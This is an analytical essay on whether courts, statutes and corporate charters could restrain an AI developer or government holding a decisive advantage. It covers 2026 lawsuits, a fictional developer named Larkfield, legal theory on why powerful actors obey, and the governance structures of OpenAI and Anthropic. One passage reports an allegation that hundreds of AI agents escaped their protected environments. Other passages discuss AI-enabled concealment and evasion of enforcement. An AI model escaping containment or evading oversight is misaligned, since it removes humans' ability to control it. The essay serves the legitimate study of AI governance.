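# Whether courts and domestic law could constrain an AI developer or government with a decisive advantage

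## What the question is and what a court order needs to take effect

Domestic law restrains companies and governments largely through courts. When a judge finds that one of them has broken a rule and orders it to pay, stop or act, it usually complies. It is an open question whether a company or government would still comply if it controlled AI far more powerful than anyone else's. Many of the existing ways to hold AI developers to their promises, from corporate charters to consumer law, depend on the losing side obeying or on somebody being able to make it obey.

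Courts are already considering a milder version of this question. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). Six weeks later, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The plaintiffs want to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

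### How large a lead counts as decisive

Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition covers the AI's effects on the world but not who owns it, so several firms and countries could have transformative AI at once without any of them dominating the rest.

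The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages that would allow complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The advantage is relative to what everyone else has, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today, and dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

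Here, "decisive advantage" means a lead in AI large enough that no rival, and perhaps no state, could stop its holder from getting its way. Requiring world domination would be too strict, because a company could defy a judge in San Francisco as long as the people who enforce the judge's orders could not make it comply.

The main technical doubt about a decisive strategic advantage also matters less under the looser sense. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, partly because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from an enemy's retaliation to a tolerable level. That is hard to do when the enemy has nuclear weapons. Courts have no such weapons, so a lead too small to disarm a nuclear power might still be large enough to obstruct the enforcement of a court order.

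### Four positions the holder might occupy

How far courts could constrain the holder of a decisive advantage depends heavily on its position relative to the state. *A leading company* is ahead of its rivals but weaker than the state that governs it, which is roughly the position of today's frontier developers. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI, observes that states can still regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose penalties, even though private firms increasingly make the most consequential decisions about frontier AI.

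An *indispensable company* is one that its state depends on. The state could still destroy it, but doing so would harm the ministries, hospitals or armed forces that run on its systems. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists societal dependence and company influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and treats each as making the other worse. Barnett classes company influence as reversible and dependence as difficult to reverse, which suggests that a state could get into this position more easily than it could get out.

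No company is stronger than its state yet. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the systems that AI companies use internally before or without releasing them, considers how one might become so. It warns that these companies could acquire sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, which people associate with sovereign states, without a state's elections and constitutional limits.

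The last possibility is that *a government, or a faction within one*, such as a president's inner circle or a security service, holds the advantage itself. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the related concern that automated law enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Courts normally rely on the executive to enforce their orders, but here they would be trying to restrain the executive or part of it.

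The borders between the four are soft. A leading company could become indispensable simply by selling to enough ministries.

### Seven links between a rule and a halted training run

Suppose that a fictional developer, Larkfield, begins a ninety-day training run for a new model. A fictional US state statute forbids runs of this size until an outside evaluator has approved the developer's safeguards, and Larkfield has no approval. The law can stop the run only if seven things are in place: a rule that applies, someone with standing to sue, a court with jurisdiction, access to the facts, a judgment in time, an effective remedy, and people who carry it out.

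The statute gives Larkfield's opponents an unusually good *rule*. Without it, they might rely on the company's charter, the founding document that sets out its purpose and who holds power over it. They could also invoke fiduciary duty, the obligation of people who manage a company or property for others to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. But directors owe that duty to the company and its shareholders, and the shareholders may well want the training run to go ahead. In practice, plaintiffs in 2026 have used general consumer law. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Florida's suit relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and also alleges a public nuisance. Legislators did not write such laws with training runs in mind, so a judge must first decide whether they apply.

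*Standing* is the right to bring a particular claim, and it usually requires a concrete injury or a power given by statute. A state attorney general often has the statutory power. A citizen who fears that Larkfield's model will cause a disaster probably has neither, because the disaster has not yet injured anyone. When Law360 put this problem to practising lawyers in *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, they were cautious. The nonprofits in San Francisco face the same problem, because California's statute generally lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have themselves lost money or property.

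The court must also have *jurisdiction*, the authority to hear this kind of case and to bind this defendant. The United States has two parallel court systems. Federal courts can hear only the cases that the Constitution or a federal statute assigns to them, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Introduction To The Federal Court System* explains. These include disputes over federal law. State courts handle most contract and injury cases, and according to U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* they have the final word on the meaning of their own state's laws. The US Supreme Court has the final word on the federal Constitution. Larkfield might well try to move the case from one system to the other. Florida's case was in federal court for a time until a judge sent it back to state court, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The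 judge held that the state's consumer claims were not federal claims merely because they rested on a breach of federal law.

A court must also have authority over each entity in a corporate structure separately. The Florida Attorney General argued in the June complaint that the court could bind the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, because the Foundation sets the safety mission and publishes the rules for how the models behave.

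A court also needs *the facts*. It can make the parties hand over documents and answer questions under oath, through a process called discovery, but a plaintiff must first know enough to bring a case. A data centre training a forbidden model looks the same from the street as one serving customers. Florida's motion relied on a press report that OpenAI and Anthropic faced tens of thousands of security incidents with their models, when the public knew of dozens. Developers can also be slow to find out. Irreplaceable Education Fund alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that hundreds of its own agents had escaped their protected environments in July 2026. Governments can be just as opaque. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* describes a nonprofit's suit to obtain records of what it calls a secret federal regime for reviewing frontier models.

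Larkfield's best defence is probably the time litigation takes. According to the chronology in Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*, Florida first sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. It took until about September 10 to settle which court would hear the case. A ninety-day run would have ended by then.

Courts do have quicker tools, which the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025) describes. A temporary restraining order prevents imminent harm for a short period while the judge considers the next step. A preliminary injunction then keeps things as they are until the case ends, and a permanent injunction can follow a full decision. But judges do not grant these orders automatically. When Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images,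 it asked for a preliminary injunction on July 29, 2026, and the court refused on September 4, 37 days later. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the main reasons: xAI had waited three months after the law passed, and it had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money could not repair. xAI was challenging a state law, but a plaintiff seeking emergency relief against Larkfield should expect similar questions.

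Delay matters more here than in most litigation because a finished model is much harder to control than an unfinished one. An order that arrives the day after a ninety-day training run ends is too late to stop the training. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The model is also easy to copy, and outsiders can hardly verify that the owner has deleted every copy.

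A *remedy* is what a court orders after finding a breach. Damages compensate the injured, penalties punish, and an injunction directs conduct. The Minnesota law carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, which would ruin a hobbyist but which a large developer could easily pay. If Larkfield expects its model to earn billions, it can treat a fine on that scale as a cost of doing business. Patell and Guest describe a similar difficulty with promises between states, where sums that look very large today may look trivial to the actor who has to pay them if AI brings enormous growth. An injunction avoids part of this problem because it is backed by contempt, a court's power to fine or jail those who disobey its orders, and great wealth weakens the threat of a fine much more than the threat of jail. Civil contempt presses people to comply or compensates those harmed by their disobedience, while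 criminal contempt punishes.

Finally, a court order takes effect only if people act on it. Suppose the judge orders Larkfield to stop and its chief executive carries on. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee tells the public that judges have "very limited authority to actually enforce court judgments". Enforcement falls to the US Marshals in federal cases and usually to sheriffs in state cases. But the order will have reached Larkfield's engineers, its bank and the firm that runs its data centre well before a marshal or sheriff arrives. A court can hold them in contempt too if they knowingly help the company defy the order.

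### Where each position strains the chain

Enforcement, the last step, is the strongest one against a leading company. Larkfield's staff do not want to go to jail, and sheriffs can enter its offices. If Larkfield escapes the court's control, it will more likely do so at an earlier step, because no rule covers the training run, the plaintiff lacks standing, or the model is finished before the judge rules.

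If Larkfield becomes indispensable, the weak point becomes the officials who decide whether to use the law at all. The attorney general may prefer not to sue a supplier that the police rely on, and the legislature may amend the statute. A judge considering a preliminary injunction normally weighs the public interest. Halting the new run would not switch off the models already in use, but Larkfield could argue that their security depends on the successor. Rules can also lapse without anyone defeating them in court. *Architecture Without an Architect?* describes how one US administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which governed exports of advanced AI chips, and the next declined to enforce it and moved to rescind it.

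If Larkfield were stronger than its state, a court could lose both access to the facts and the ability to enforce its order. A company with better intelligence and cyber tools than its government might conceal the training run or disable the systems of the agency sent to stop it. The training would then continue even if the statute, the plaintiff and the judgment were all sound.

If a government were in Larkfield's place, almost everything a court order needs to take effect would be vulnerable. A government can exempt itself from the statute. Sovereign immunity, the rule that people can sue a government only where it has consented, may keep plaintiffs out of court. In the United States, the state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from court when disclosure would endanger national security. The Congressional Research Service notes that money damages are generally unavailable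 in challenges to federal policies. The marshals are part of the Justice Department, although a statute obliges them to execute lawful court orders. A president can pardon criminal contempt, though not civil contempt.

Noll (2025), in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*, argues that judges can enforce their orders without relying on the executive, for example by imposing sanctions short of custody or appointing their own deputies. If only a faction of the state defies the court, other parts of the state may side with the court, and the outcome then depends on whom soldiers and officials choose to follow.

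### Two views of what holds the chain together

One view is that law is only as strong as the force behind it. A holder of decisive advantage would obey a court only when it was convenient, and the quality of the statute or judgment would make little difference. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) comes close to this position. It argues that the power of autonomous AI neither comes from law nor needs its authorisation, and that as this power spreads through government, the state will become less able to govern it and in some areas will matter only as a customer.

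The opposing view starts from the fact that law has bound very powerful actors before. On this view, even an actor with overwhelming strength in one field depends on other people to get anything done, and those people may side with the court, though theories of obedience differ on why. For example, a chief executive needs engineers and a bank, and a president needs officers who will follow an order that a judge has declared unlawful.

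The sharpest disagreement is over whether a holder of transformative AI would still need those people. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that once AI systems do the work of officials and soldiers, there may be no human able to reject or delay an unlawful order. Past obedience to courts would then be a weaker guide to future obedience, because the people who made defiance difficult would have been replaced.

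## Why powerful actors obey courts at all

The executive commands the military, the legislature controls public money, and courts depend on the executive even to carry out their rulings. In *Federalist No. 78*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton wrote that the judiciary has "neither FORCE nor WILL but merely judgment". He offered this as reassurance that courts would be the branch least dangerous to political rights. But it doesn't explain why anyone who controls soldiers or money would obey a judge. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, quotes another scholar who asks why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels".

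### Threats and shared rules

The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin thought of law as the command of a sovereign, backed by force. This fits Larkfield, the fictional developer, well enough, because the state that tells it to stop training can punish it if it carries on. But it fits a government badly, because nobody stands above the sovereign to punish it. As Goldsmith and Levinson recount in *Law for States* (2009), Austin therefore classed constitutional law, along with international law, as "positive morality" rather than law properly so called.

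H. L. A. Hart answered Austin in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart pointed out that a gunman who demands money also gives an order backed by a threat, yet nobody thinks the victim has a legal duty to pay. For Hart, a legal system exists when most people obey its rules and officials share a standard for deciding which rules count as law. Officials treat that standard as binding on themselves and criticise colleagues who depart from it. On this view, a sheriff who enters Larkfield's offices is doing what the sheriff and the judge both accept a valid court order requires, even if nobody has threatened the sheriff.

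If Austin is right, a court order stops constraining a defendant who becomes stronger than the state. Hart's theory implies that the order could still constrain that defendant as long as officials kept accepting it, but that it could also fail if they stopped, even if no one's strength had changed. Hart does not explain why officials keep accepting a rule when they would benefit from breaking it, and political scientists and economists have since tried to explain why.

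### Why a ruler can wrong one group at a time

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats respect for rights as a coordination problem among citizens, because each group's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In the paper's model, two groups can remove a ruler only if they act together.

In an example with invented numbers, a ruler governs farmers and merchants, and each group owns property worth 10. The ruler can seize 4 from the farmers. A group that resists loses 1. If both groups resist, the farmers get their property back and the ruler loses an office worth 20.

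| Response to the seizure | Farmers end with | Merchants end with | Ruler gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group resists | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Only the farmers resist | 5 | 10 | +4 |
| Only the merchants resist | 6 | 9 | +4 |
| Both groups resist | 9 | 9 | −20 |

The merchants do better by staying out, since they keep 10 instead of 9. The farmers can see this, so they do not resist either, and the ruler keeps the 4. Next year the ruler can do the same to the merchants.

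The merchants have a reason to help the farmers only if they look ahead. They lose 1 by helping, but if the farmers will defend them later in return, they are protected against a future loss of 4. Helping is then worthwhile if they see more than a one-in-four chance of being the next victims. A ruler can undermine this alliance by sharing the proceeds. If the merchants receive 1 of the 4 for keeping quiet, they give up 2 by helping, so the chance has to exceed one in two.

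The ruler's incentives are more encouraging. With 4 to gain and 20 to lose, even a one-in-six chance of joint resistance removes the expected profit, so the groups do not need to be certain of each other's support. Most of the difficulty is in agreeing on what counts as a violation. The farmers may see a new grain levy as theft while the merchants see it as an ordinary tax. Weingast argues that groups in different situations will struggle to resolve such disagreements on their own. A constitution, or an agreement between leaders, can set a limit that both groups recognise, and he applies this idea to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688.

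A court can do the same in a particular case by announcing that the ruler has crossed the line. Levinson traces this idea to James Madison and notes that later scholars compare the court to a fire alarm. He considers the idea seriously limited because the warning works when a ruler cheats the public as a whole, but much of constitutional law protects minorities from majorities, and a majority may not want to help. A government with a decisive advantage could exploit this by moving against one unpopular company, agency or region at a time.

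### Punishment without police

People can resist without rebelling, for example by joining a boycott. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) ask whether law could work with no official enforcement at all. In their model, a seller deals repeatedly with two buyers, and the only punishment is a boycott. In an illustrative case where the price is 12, the cost is 7, and future profits count as much as present ones, an honest seller earns 5 per sale, or 20 from four sales over two periods. A seller who takes one buyer's money in the first period and delivers nothing of value saves the cost of 7. That seller earns 22 in total if only the cheated buyer stays away afterwards, but 17 if both do, so cheating pays only if the other buyer keeps buying.

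The second buyer has to give up a purchase to punish a wrong done to someone else. That buyer must also agree that it was a wrong, but buyers judge late or faulty deliveries by private standards. Hadfield and Weingast's solution is an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not and needs no police. Their examples range from village elders and a merchants' guild to the US Supreme Court, and they cite medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places that apparently had legal order without a central enforcer.

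The institution's rules must be general, stable, open and impersonal, because buyers will make sacrifices for a system only if they expect the same rules to protect them later. By joining the boycott, a buyer shows the others that the system is still worth supporting. If one buyer drops out, the others infer that the system has stopped working. On this account, when a judge bends the rules for a favoured company, everyone who might have helped to enforce the next judgment has less reason to do so.

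In the model, everyone can see what the seller delivered, but outsiders may not know that an AI developer is training a forbidden system. The model's buyers can also go without the product for a while, whereas a hospital or defence ministry that runs on one company's systems may be unable to boycott that company.

### Why governments keep constitutions they could break

Goldsmith and Levinson point out that courts are part of the government and cannot force the rest of it to comply. Constitutional law therefore lacks an enforcer above the state, a weakness sceptics usually find in international law. A state can normally force a company to obey the law, though. If Larkfield became too powerful for its state to coerce, ordinary statutes would bind it only in the way that a constitution binds a government.

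Courts can constrain powerful actors. Levinson argues that powerful people obey constitutions because they get things they want in return. One benefit is a way to end disputes. After the 2000 US presidential election, both sides cared intensely about who had won, but both also needed a peaceful settlement, and the Supreme Court's ruling in *Bush v. Gore* provided one. Another benefit is insurance. A governing party that expects to lose power some day may tolerate independent courts now because they will restrain its rivals later.

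People also build careers, parties and businesses around existing institutions and would lose if those institutions collapsed. Lawyers are one example, and Levinson notes that the American bar has mobilised to defend judicial independence. Because these benefits come together, an actor may accept a ruling it hates to keep the benefits it values. Larkfield has a similar reason to obey, because the court that halts its training run also enforces its contracts and protects its property from seizure.

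### How many helpers have to refuse

In an invented example, a judge has ordered Larkfield to stop its training run, and Larkfield is considering whether to carry on. It would gain 30 units from defying the order, but lose 100 units times the share of needed helpers who refuse to cooperate, counting staff, banks, suppliers and the police who protect its buildings. Larkfield therefore comes out ahead only if fewer than 30% refuse. If 10% refuse, it loses 10 units and ends up 20 ahead, while if half refuse, it loses 50 and ends up 20 behind.

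A clear court ruling changes the share of helpers who refuse, but not the 30 or the 100. Before the ruling, an engineer may doubt that the statute covers this training run, or may be sure it does but expect to be the only one to walk out. The ruling settles the legal point in public, so each helper knows that the others have heard the same answer. Anyone who knowingly helps Larkfield defy it also risks being held in contempt.

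Suppose 10% of the helpers will refuse regardless, and another 20% will refuse if a court clearly rules against Larkfield. A further 25%, the cautious group, will refuse only if they expect at least 30% of all the helpers to do so. With no ruling, refusals stay at 10% and Larkfield carries on. A clear ruling raises refusals to 30%, which is enough for the cautious group to join, bringing the total to 55%. Larkfield then loses 25 by defying the court. If the judge writes a muddled opinion and only half of those who would follow a clear ruling refuse, refusals stop at 20%, the cautious group stays at work, and Larkfield still gains 10. The clarity of the opinion can therefore decide whether the order works, even though the judge has the same force in both cases.

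Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, reach a similar conclusion about governments. In their model, a ruler depends on administrators, who may be slow to carry out illegal orders. The ruler may then prefer a lawful policy that administrators carry out well to an unlawful one that they carry out badly. But the administrators also face a coordination problem, so the same law can restrain a ruler tightly or hardly at all, depending on what they expect one another to do.

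The example treats all helpers as equal, which they are not. The firm that runs Larkfield's data centre could stop the training by itself, while a hundred people in the sales department could not. The figure of 100 also holds only if Larkfield cannot replace the people who refuse, which is the assumption that advanced AI threatens most directly.

### When money penalties do not deter

Fines and damages are meant to make defiance expensive even when no one refuses to go along with it, but they fail if the defendant cannot pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a firm with assets of $10 million runs a 10% risk of causing $100 million of harm, and could remove the risk by spending $2 million. The expected harm is $10 million, so society would be better off if the firm took the precaution. But the firm cannot lose more than its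 $10 million in assets, so its expected loss is only $1 million, and it saves money by taking the risk.

Even a very rich AI developer could be judgment-proof in this sense if it caused a catastrophe whose damage exceeded the company's entire value. Raising the penalty would not help, since the company could not pay the existing one. The usual remedies are to act before the harm occurs, through safety rules or injunctions, or to require the company to carry insurance.

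Capped penalties such as Minnesota's have the opposite weakness, since a large developer could pay far more than the law allows a court to demand. As with a small firm that cannot pay, the threat is only as large as the smallest of three sums: the harm, the defendant's wealth and the legal cap.

A capped fine worth 1 would lower Larkfield's gain from defiance from 30 to 29, so refusals by 29% of its helpers, rather than 30%, would be enough to deter it. Such a fine matters mainly because it publicly establishes that the company broke the law, which may persuade some of those helpers to leave.

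### The sceptical reply

A long record of obedience may overstate how much courts constrain powerful actors. If a court orders a company to publish a safety report that it was about to publish anyway, the company complies, but the order hasn't constrained it. Goldsmith and Levinson suspect that many constitutional rules "lock doors that powerful political actors do not much care about opening". Judges also avoid some rulings that powerful actors would resist. In 2011, Levinson thought it nearly inconceivable that the Supreme Court would try to set tax rates or end the war in Afghanistan, and expected politicians to defy or discipline the Court if it did.

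This cannot be the whole explanation, because American governments have put up with unpopular rulings on school prayer, flag burning and the rights of criminal defendants, and popular presidents have left office when their terms ended. Some of this may be habit, and some is probably conviction. In a reply to Levinson, Chafetz argues that people keep to constitutions partly because they feel morally obliged to abide by the community's decisions. But conviction can work against the law. Levinson's example is Abraham Lincoln, who put saving the Union ahead of constitutional limits on his office. The head of an AI company who sincerely believed that a pause would hand the lead to a dangerous rival might reason the same way, and so might many of the engineers whose refusal the court was counting on.

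More troubling, the evidence suggests that legal constraints weaken when the stakes are high. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, find that by about 1800 American constitutional democracy sustained itself on every issue except slavery, over which the country later went to war. Levinson observes more generally that political actors follow clear constitutional text on minor questions but interpret their way around it when enough is at stake. Higher stakes also make deterrence harder in the refusal example. If defiance gained Larkfield 90, 90% of the helpers would have to refuse to deter it, and if it gained more than 100, even refusal by all of them would not be enough.

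A decisive advantage would also weaken the insurance motive. Levinson expects a party with no prospect of losing power within its political horizon to gain more from unchecked power than from independent courts. He suggests that attacks on the Supreme Court by dominant majorities after the Civil War and during the New Deal may be examples. Those majorities still faced elections, so a government or company that no rival could ever displace would have even less reason to protect the courts for its own future use.

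## Who can amend or override the charters of OpenAI and Anthropic

A company that dislikes one of its own rules can often change the rule instead of defying a court. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written a public purpose into their charters and given a separate body, or mission guardian, power over the board to protect that purpose rather than investors. OpenAI's guardian is the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. A court can enforce these arrangements only while they exist, so the protection they offer depends on who can abolish them.

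### How a Delaware company changes its charter

Both companies are Delaware corporations. Under section 242 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board of directors must normally approve a charter amendment before stockholders vote on it. The amendment then needs a majority of all outstanding voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Stockholders cannot start the process themselves, which gives whoever picks the board a strong position.

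A charter can make amendment harder by requiring a supermajority vote, and the company can then lower that threshold only by the same supermajority. The charter may also create a special class of shares, and Delaware law gives that class a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary shares and one special share whose holder appoints the directors. Even if the holders of all 1,000 ordinary shares vote to abolish that power, the amendment fails unless the holder of the special share agrees.

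A company can get around a veto over charter amendments by merging with a subsidiary and adopting a new charter as part of the merger. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court gave preferred stockholders a class vote on such a merger, but only because the charter expressly covered changes made by merger. If the charter lacks such language, a guardian that holds the veto could lose its rights without a vote.

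OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit with a public purpose stated in the charter. Until 2020, a Delaware PBC needed a two-thirds vote of its stock to give up that status. The legislature then repealed that requirement, so a majority is now enough unless the company's charter requires more. The repeal also made it easier to convert existing PBCs whose charters didn't set a higher threshold.

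Elon Musk's xAI seems to have taken the equivalent step under Nevada law. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had ended its benefit corporation status by May 2024. If so, the change drew little public attention for more than a year.

### OpenAI's approval rights and the way out

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), OpenAI Group. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the equity (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*), but it controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N stock. The main terms of the restructuring are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI that settled the state's review.

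Paragraph 8 of the memorandum requires OpenAI Group's charter to make directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Directors of a PBC ordinarily weigh the stockholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. If a new model would earn $20 billion but might help someone build a biological weapon, directors of an ordinary PBC could take the $20 billion into account, but OpenAI Group's directors could not.

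The rule still leaves room for directors to consider money, because a director could sincerely believe that a richer OpenAI would better serve its mission of ensuring that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity. The directors would also often decide whether a question counts as a safety issue.

Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval for six kinds of change:

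- amending its corporate governance guidelines;
- amending Article III of its charter, which states the mission;
- selling the company or its material assets;
- issuing more Class N stock;
- creating other shares that can vote for directors, with an exception for some Class B shares;
- changing the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N stock.

The last item expressly includes changes made by merger, which closes the gap that *Avatex* exposed. But the list does not mention the mission-only rule for safety decisions. If that rule is outside Article III, the company might be able to amend it without the Foundation's written approval, unless the change also harmed the rights attached to Class N stock. The Foundation could still block the amendment indirectly, because it appoints the directors who would have to propose it.

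The power to remove directors is less clear than the power to appoint them. Paragraph 2 gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them, which leaves room for another group to hold a removal power too. The memorandum also does not say how many votes a removal requires. On a Foundation board of nine, a simple majority would need five votes and a two-thirds rule would need six, so one director's vote could decide whether the Foundation can act against the company's leadership.

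All of these powers last only while the Foundation holds its Class N stock, and under paragraph 2 the Foundation's own board decides whether to give that stock up. Investors cannot vote the Foundation out, but they could make it an offer. If they were willing to pay more for a company free of the Foundation's control, the Foundation's 26% stake would rise in value, and its directors might persuade themselves that the extra money would do more good than the control.

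The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission, so they could not lawfully sell control just to enrich investors. But many of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who studies nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some effort to separate the boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 with only a non-voting observer's seat at the company. The memorandum also requires at least one Foundation director besides the committee's chair not to sit on the company's board.

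The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in Class N rights. Giving up the stock is not explicitly listed, but it would presumably count as a change of control.

### Anthropic's three amendment routes

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company amended its charter to create a class of shares, Class T, that only the trust would hold. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 article by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the arrangement, describes it as a "purpose trust", whose trustees pursue a stated purpose rather than the interests of particular beneficiaries. The company picked the original five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. At first they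 could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and their share was to grow to a majority.

Morley and colleagues set out three ways to change the trust's powers in any important respect:

- *Trustees and stockholders* could agree on an amendment.
- *Trustees and directors* could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board.
- *A supermajority of stockholders* could act alone, without the trustees' consent.

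The route through the directors should be closed by now, because the trust can elect four of the seven directors. The stockholders' route is an override clause, a provision that lets some group amend, suspend or abolish an arrangement that protects the mission. Anthropic's lawyers called the clause a "failsafe" against the trustees and said the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful.

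They did not give the percentages. The entry *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* on Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses a language model to check its entries, puts the threshold at 75% of the voting power until November 2025. The site's check rates that entry only partly correct, because 75% was one of two alternative tests and the count left out Class T and some non-voting stock. The later threshold is reportedly 85%, but the evidence is weak.

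Outsiders have also struggled to locate the stockholders' override of the trust. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter, the trust agreement and the related contracts all used the same amendment process. But *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported that the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 gave other stockholders no way to overrule the trust, and that converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

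### What changed when Anthropic went public

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, and its stock began trading on November 19. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for the sale, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
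| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds one share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT, which holds one share | Electing and removing the directors who form the board's majority | No |

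The new Class F share changes who can amend Anthropic's charter by giving the founders 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. If Delaware's ordinary majority rule applies, they can pass or block anything put to that vote. The board must still propose each amendment, and the trust picks most of the board. The founders and the trust's directors can therefore each block an ordinary charter change, including one to drop PBC status.

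The founders can use this power only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at their company for 90 days. Dastin and Kerber of Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer would need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

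The employees' Class E stock gives them a say over one of the trust's four board seats, held by a "designated" director, according to a TechCrunch report retold in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). When the trust chooses that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote.

A single seat matters because the trust's majority is only four to three. If the employees reject its choice, the trust has three directors whom nobody can contest, and it must find a fourth who is acceptable to the committee or the staff. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that employees also lose their voting stock if they join a competitor.

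When loops described the board in October, one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May 2026. That left three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere, and under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties. The trust therefore had no majority for as long as it left the seat empty, even though nobody had amended anything.

### How many votes it would take to remove the trust

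Rijo lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the exhibits Anthropic filed in October, so the rules for ending the trust are now public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He may mean only the contest over the designated director. If he means that founders and employees can end the trust itself, public investors have no part in that decision.

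Alternatively, the older stockholder override may survive, with a threshold of 85% of all votes, including the founders'. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote and Class A holders have the other 49.9%, so an attempt to remove the trust could not reach 85% without the founders. If the founders supported it, it would still need about 70% of the Class A votes.

The founders also own Class A stock, about 240 million shares each or roughly 1.7 billion in total, according to Lichtenberg. He also reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies that the founders own about a tenth of it. With those shares, they would need about two-thirds of the Class A votes held by others, and possibly fewer, because the stock held by Amazon, Google and other partners carries no vote.

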